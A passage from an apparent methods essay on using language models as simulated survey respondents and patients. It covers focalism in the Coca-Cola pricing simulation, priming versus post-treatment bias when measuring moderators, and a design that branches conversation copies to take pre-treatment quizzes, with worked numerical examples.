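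There is another reason to doubt the stable estimates in the survey setting. The added questions include whether the US borders are secure and how immigration affects the local economy. A model with those answers in its profile can mostly infer from them what to say about illegal immigration, whatever statement it has just seen. The estimate would then be stable because the profile determines the answer.

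### When stated attributes count for too much

In a simulation of Coca-Cola purchases, Gui and Toubia fixed the competing product's price at $8.26 so that the model wouldn't guess it. The simulated customers then bought the Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competing product and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers often don't notice what the competing product costs, and many prefer one brand anyway. The simulated customers' focus on the stated price is an example of what psychologists call focalism, which is excessive attention to whatever is in front of someone.

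In another test, Gui and Toubia simulated a panel of real consumers for whom they had detailed survey data, and added attributes to the profiles step by step. The error is the average gap between simulated and actual purchase probabilities:

| Attributes in the profile | Error |
|---|---|
| 14 demographic attributes | 0.225 |
| 15, adding how easily the person spends money | 0.097 |
| 18, adding attitudes to time and risk | 0.141 |
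| 25, adding financial and environmental attitudes, among others | 0.203 |
| 30, adding personality traits | 0.193 |

Adding one well-chosen attribute to the prompt cut the error by more than half, and adding the next ten undid most of that gain. Focalism is a plausible explanation, but the researchers added the attributes in only one order. The later attributes may have increased the error because of their content or because they made the prompt long. Randomizing the order would help distinguish these two possibilities.

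Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment, using an alternative prompt which explains that the price was drawn at random from a given range and that the customer sees only one price. This reduced the error for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still far too high for setting prices. Fine-tuning on the survey data helped much more, lowering the error to 0.134 with the original prompt and 0.113 with the alternative.

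However, the new prompt also changes the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. Some of the improvement may come from this change, which researchers could test using a third prompt with the expert role but without the randomization. The expert role also suits a single prediction better than a long conversation, in which the model has to write as the user would.

### Asking before or after the treatment

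To find out which patients do worse with technical language, the developer has to measure their medical knowledge. In a trial with people, a quiz before the explanation may make them read it more attentively, and a quiz afterward may measure what they have just learned. METR could ask the developers in its trial to rate tasks before randomization with little risk, but asking people beforehand about a politically sensitive attitude may change how they respond to a political message.

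Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, work out what an experimenter can learn from each order. They take the true moderator M* to be its value before treatment, and the true outcome Y*(t) to be the outcome under treatment t when nobody has asked about the moderator first. For a yes-or-no moderator, the quantity of interest is the difference between the effects in the two groups:

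δ = E[Y*(1) − Y*(0) | M* = 1] − E[Y*(1) − Y*(0) | M* = 0]

No participant can provide both M* and Y*, because asking for M* in time means asking before the outcome. If the outcome is also yes or no, δ could be anything from −2 to 2 before we see any data. Random assignment of the treatment narrows this range very little:

| Design | What it measures | What randomization alone shows about δ |
|---|---|---|
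| Pre-test: ask everyone before | True moderator, possibly primed outcome | Nothing: −2 to 2 |
| Post-test: ask everyone after | True outcome, possibly changed moderator | A range never narrower than −1 to 1 |
| Randomized placement: ask a random part of the sample before and the rest after | Each in different people | How common each value of the moderator is, but not the sign of δ |

These ranges allow for extreme cases, such as a question that turns every supporter of a candidate into an opponent and vice versa. To narrow the ranges, the analyst has to limit such cases by assumption. Suppose that asking first can move people's outcomes in only one direction, and that it changes the outcome for at most a share θ of people in each arm and subgroup. Priming can then distort each subgroup's effect by at most θ, so δ lies within 2θ of the ordinary pre-test estimate. For the post-test design,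 the analyst can assume that asking late moves the moderator in only one direction, or that the control treatment doesn't change it.

Blackwell and colleagues apply this to Horowitz and Klaus's experiment in Kenya, which used randomized placement. Participants heard a campaign speech with or without an appeal about land, and the moderator was how insecure they felt about their own land. Among 375 members of one ethnic group, the ordinary estimates suggest the appeal worked 25 to 50 points better on people who felt insecure.

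The estimate from people asked afterwards is sensitive to how many of them answered differently because of the question's timing. If 2% did, the smallest share consistent with the data, δ would lie between 0.38 and 0.64. If 12% did, which Blackwell and colleagues consider reasonable, δ would lie between −1.02 and 1.14. The estimate from people asked beforehand is more robust, since priming would have to affect about 20% of them before the range included zero. Both calculations leave out sampling error, which is enough by itself to make each result inconclusive.

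### Experiments on question placement

Experiments that vary when the moderator is measured have so far found small differences. Albertson and Jessee (2022), in *Moderator Placement in Survey Experiments*, repeated a classic study which found that Americans are more likely to say the government spends too much on "welfare" than on "assistance to the poor". They asked 1,590 people about racial resentment, either before or after the spending question. On a scale from −1 to 1, the wording changed answers by 0.27. The estimated effect was 0.04 smaller when the resentment questions came afterwards, a difference well within chance (p = 0.59). The wording had no clear effect on resentment. They note that they can't rule out modest differences.

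Blackwell and colleagues report that Sheagley and Clifford found similar effects whether the same moderators were measured just before the treatment or in an earlier survey. *Where to Place Sensitive Questions* finds that measures of prejudice are robust to their position and leans towards asking before the treatment. Asking first therefore seems a sensible default for surveys of people, although these results don't guarantee that a different question would be harmless.

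They are weaker evidence about models, because people may soon forget a survey question, while a model's context keeps both the question and the answer word for word. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Zhicheng Lin, 2027) describes a study in which changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. Adding a quiz about diabetes changes the prompt much more than relabelling two options.

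### Asking a separate copy

With a simulated patient, the developer can avoid the choice by saving the context just before the explanation and copying it. One copy gets a quiz about diabetes, and the developer records the result and discards that copy. The other copies get the plain or technical explanation without the quiz, so the quiz result is pre-treatment and the quiz can't prime the treated copies.

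Lin and colleagues also ask each question in its own branch of the conversation, which keeps the questions from influencing each other, but they branch after the treatment. That is the right time to check for drift, but the answers can't serve as moderators. Also asking the questions in a copy made before the treatment would provide moderators and make drift easier to detect. If both explanations made the model simulate more knowledgeable patients, the two arms would look alike, and only a comparison with the earlier copy would reveal the change.

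Suppose there are 200 patient profiles with long life stories. In half of them, the patient has worked as a nurse, and in the other half, the patient has never dealt with illness before. As in the earlier example, the technical explanation lowers understanding by 30 points among patients without medical knowledge and has no effect on the others. The model now keeps to the life story in both arms, so there is no drift. One copy of each profile takes the quiz, and the result matches the life story 90% of the time:

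| | Patients who pass | Patients who fail | Gap between the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects, if the quiz made no errors | 0 | −30 points | 30 points |
| Grouped by one copy's result | −3 points | −27 points | 24 points |
| Grouped by the majority of five copies | −0.3 points | −29.7 points | about 29.5 points |

Sampling noise makes the moderator look weaker than it is, as it does when control runs are used to group prompts. Using more copies solves this if their errors are independent. But if the wording of a quiz question misleads the model, all five copies may give the same wrong answer, so the developer should vary the wording too.

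### Attributes that differ between copies

This works because the life story determines how much the patient knows. If the profile includes only an age and a diagnosis, there may be nothing for the quiz to measure. Lin and colleagues point out that a short profile defines a distribution over users rather than a single user, so the copy that takes the quiz may end up with medical knowledge that the copy that gets the explanation lacks.

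Suppose that 60% of copies turn into patients with medical knowledge, whichever explanation they receive. Each copy does this independently, so passing the quiz in one copy doesn't predict whether the patient in another has medical knowledge. In both groups, 60% of patients would have medical knowledge, and the estimated effect would be −12 points. The developer would conclude that medical knowledge makes no difference, although the true gap is 30 points. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve this, because the copies contain different text from the quiz or the explanation onwards, and the model can still give the patient medical knowledge in one copy but not in another.

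Researchers can still estimate how often a profile produces a patient with medical knowledge by running many copies of it. This rate is a legitimate moderator, like a prompt's rate of remarks in the refusal experiment, but it describes the profile, not the patient in a particular conversation. If one kind of profile produces such patients 80% of the time and another 40%, and the explanation doesn't change these rates, the explanation's effects will be −6 and −18 points, respectively. The 12-point gap is correct for the two kinds of profile, but it is much smaller than the gap between the two kinds of patient.

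To study patients, the developer has to set their medical knowledge before the treatment by writing it into the profile in both arms. Simulated patients in the treatment arm may then give this information too much weight, as with the competing price in the Coca-Cola test. A background fact, such as twenty years of nursing, may attract less attention than an explicit rating of the patient's medical knowledge.

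The developer can check this by running each profile with and without the added line, which is a version of randomized placement. If the effect of the explanation differs between the versions, the line may have made medical knowledge too prominent, or it may have stopped the drift. Asking about medical knowledge in branches made after the explanation would help distinguish these possibilities. If the answers differ between arms without the line but match when it is included, the line has reduced the drift. If they match in both versions, prominence is the more likely reason for the difference in effect.
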